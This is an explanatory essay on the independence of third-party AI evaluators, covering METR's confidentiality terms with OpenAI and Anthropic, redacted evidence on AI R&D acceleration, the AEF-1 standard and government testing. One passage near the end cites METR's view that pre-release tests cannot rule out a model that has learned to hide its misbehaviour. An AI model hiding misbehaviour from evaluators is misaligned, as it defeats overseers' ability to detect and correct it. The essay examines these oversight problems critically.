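If a developer can block publication of an evaluator's report, a missing report may mean that nobody ran a test or that the developer blocked the result. The reports that are published can still be accurate. Letting the developer rewrite the conclusions would be worse, because a reassuring report could then hide a bad result.

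The evaluator takes some things on trust, including the developer's answers to questions, scores from the developer's internal tests, and the developer's assurance that the model being tested is the one it will release.

### GPT-5.6 Sol under OpenAI's terms

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review.

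OpenAI had the legal right to block any of METR's conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore says the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight, although it considers the arrangement a good step forward.

METR had accepted the same terms for GPT-5 in August 2025, when none of the other reports on its website had needed a developer's approval. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the cuts to that report: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato says the cuts changed neither the conclusions nor the tone. But readers would have needed the checklist details to judge how reliable OpenAI's assurances were.

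METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol depended even more on trust in the developer. METR had no time horizon it could endorse, so it relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI when it concluded that the model didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Because OpenAI both set the threshold and supplied part of the evidence, METR was not an independent check on this point, though its conclusion may well be right.

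After the release, outsiders could run the public model on their own tasks, but they still needed OpenAI's help to repeat the tests that used the railfree version or the raw reasoning.

### Every report has its own terms

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and that public reports often omit critical details of the method. METR's agreements show how much the terms can vary. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

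| Evaluation | What the company could do | What METR told readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Redact its own non-public information, or withdraw silently before approving any of it | Noted redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Review and approve the whole text | The review changed no conclusions |
| Acceleration at Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | Most of the key evidence was missing, with a table of what it could and couldn't discuss |

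Evaluators had more editorial freedom in the Frontier Risk Report than in the later GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, so their terms have not improved steadily.

METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships affected the Frontier Risk Report. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is of little use for determining which company has the most capable model.

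### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

In the November assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They put in about half a person-year of work and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

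Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of the data it saw, which included training metrics, the computing power used in each area of training, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speedup, and forecasts for a future model. Running benchmarks on a released model could not provide any of this data.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

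Overall, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, a limit that press reports could easily omit. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago.

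METR also guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which are the parts of research that might stop the pace from rising further.

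Readers know that important evidence is missing and roughly what kind it is, but they can't tell how strongly it supports METR's conclusion. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it the kind an expert reader would most want to see.

### What readers can check

Anyone can compare the benchmark scores of Anthropic's released models over time. Mowshowitz thinks these scores alone could be explained by a single jump in progress with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation much harder to defend. The evidence readers can check is therefore compatible with a weaker conclusion than METR's.

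METR got a ratio of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Publishing this figure counts in METR's favour, since it gives readers a reason to doubt the headline result.

The access also revealed a difference between what Anthropic wrote publicly and privately. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August Anthropic told the public AI had made its research much faster but had not yet doubled its speed. In a private version that METR read, the company put its central estimate just below a doubling and said the speedup might plausibly have exceeded that. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

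METR's intervals are so wide that a gap of 0.03 is meaningless by itself, but the public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", sounds more certain than the private estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

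METR (2026) had already written in May that Anthropic's February report on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions. METR was therefore willing to publish criticism of a company it depends on for access, though outsiders can't tell whether the criticism would have been harsher without that dependence.

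### AEF-1

AEF-1, in full *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is an attempt to standardise these arrangements. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published it in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* describes it as a "standard and checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), it covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency, and METR staff contributed to it.

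*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the Forum's eight founding members, which include Transluce, METR, the research institute RAND and a Princeton group that tests AI agents. Evaluators know the practical problems, but they were also writing rules for themselves. The European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models, endorsed key provisions of the standard, which gives it some outside support.

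Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest have large gaps:

- The employment check misses recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers.
- Evaluators must disclose ownership by a developer's competitor, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor to control them.
- The rules are lenient about family, friends and colleagues.
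- Donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- The standard can't stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation.

A revised standard could fix most of these problems by requiring more disclosure or a waiting period between jobs. The evaluator's need for future access is harder to fix, because it gives the developer power over the evaluator even if nobody makes a threat. A law or long-term contract that guaranteed access whatever the findings would address this more directly than further disclosure.

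In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published stronger conditions for evaluators who work inside companies. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, rules out evaluators that an AI company owns or governs, or that have other significant business with one. No payment may depend on the findings, and evaluators must keep full editorial control. METR's assessment of Anthropic only partly meets the last condition, because METR controlled its conclusions but not how much of the evidence it could publish.

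### Government testers and the law

CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain also test models before release. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and the tests covered software engineering among other areas.

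Government testers don't depend on donors or customers, and they can draw on classified knowledge in areas such as hacking. But they got access to models by agreement, so a developer could still choose how much to show them. They also help to set testing methods. AISI describes the first best-practice guidance from an international network of government testing institutes, and this guidance is also meant for third-party evaluators.

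The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but allows internal testing. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary Code of Practice also commit to using qualified independent evaluators except, for instance, when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts and request access to the model. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports the results of a workshop on how qualified and independent such evaluators should be.

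Outside testing is mostly voluntary in the United States. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to use any. A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Developers may still feel pressure to take part, because the federal government also controls technology exports. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys other state, federal and industry plans.

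The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI companies, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate" to confirm safety claims or add expertise, which leaves the choice with developers. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. That is an overstatement, because governments also run tests, but METR, like those vendors, needs a company's invitation to gain access.

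The federation's clearinghouse would accredit and fund evaluators. Under a related proposal in Tech Policy Press, leading AI companies would pay into a common fund for assessments. Pooling the money would make an evaluator's income less dependent on any one developer, but it wouldn't by itself give the evaluator access or stop a developer from redacting a report.

### Deeper access or freer publication?

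Deep access lets evaluators answer questions that outside tests can't, because only someone inside a company can compare its unreleased models with its public ones, read its private forecasts, or check how it trained a model. Deep access may also become more important for judging cheating, since METR says that a traditional test before release can't rule out that a model has merely learned to hide its misbehaviour. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic committed to ongoing access for embedded evaluators in September 2026 and gave METR employee-level access in October.

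Developers usually require evaluators to keep what they learn confidential. They have some reason to, because an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR has disclosed two security incidents from 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in one and probed METR's systems in the other. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

An evaluator with less access can publish its whole calculation. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, started from Anthropic's public statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line is worth as much as before, all the economic models he tried imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree. A reader who thinks AI-written code takes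 twice as many lines to do the same job can redo the calculation with four instead of eight.

A weakness of Kwa's method is that it relies on Anthropic's eightfold figure, which readers have to trust. The figure also measures researchers' output, not the rate at which models improve. Free publication lets readers challenge the reasoning, but it doesn't let them check the numbers behind it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should go inside companies and then publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they could judge its reasoning. She argues that publishing the evidence would help companies learn from one another, bring in scientists with different incentives, and expose evaluators who are careless or too friendly to the company. She accepts that some redactions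 are unavoidable.

Shallow access with free publication is usually preferable for checking a claim that a new model is better at coding, since many groups can test the model after release and compare results. Evaluators need deep access to publish much about how fast a company is improving its unreleased models. When secrecy is unavoidable, a second evaluator could examine the same confidential evidence. The AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to embed several organisations and let them say where their conclusions differ. Two evaluators could then disclose that they disagree about the pace of progress without revealing the confidential data.
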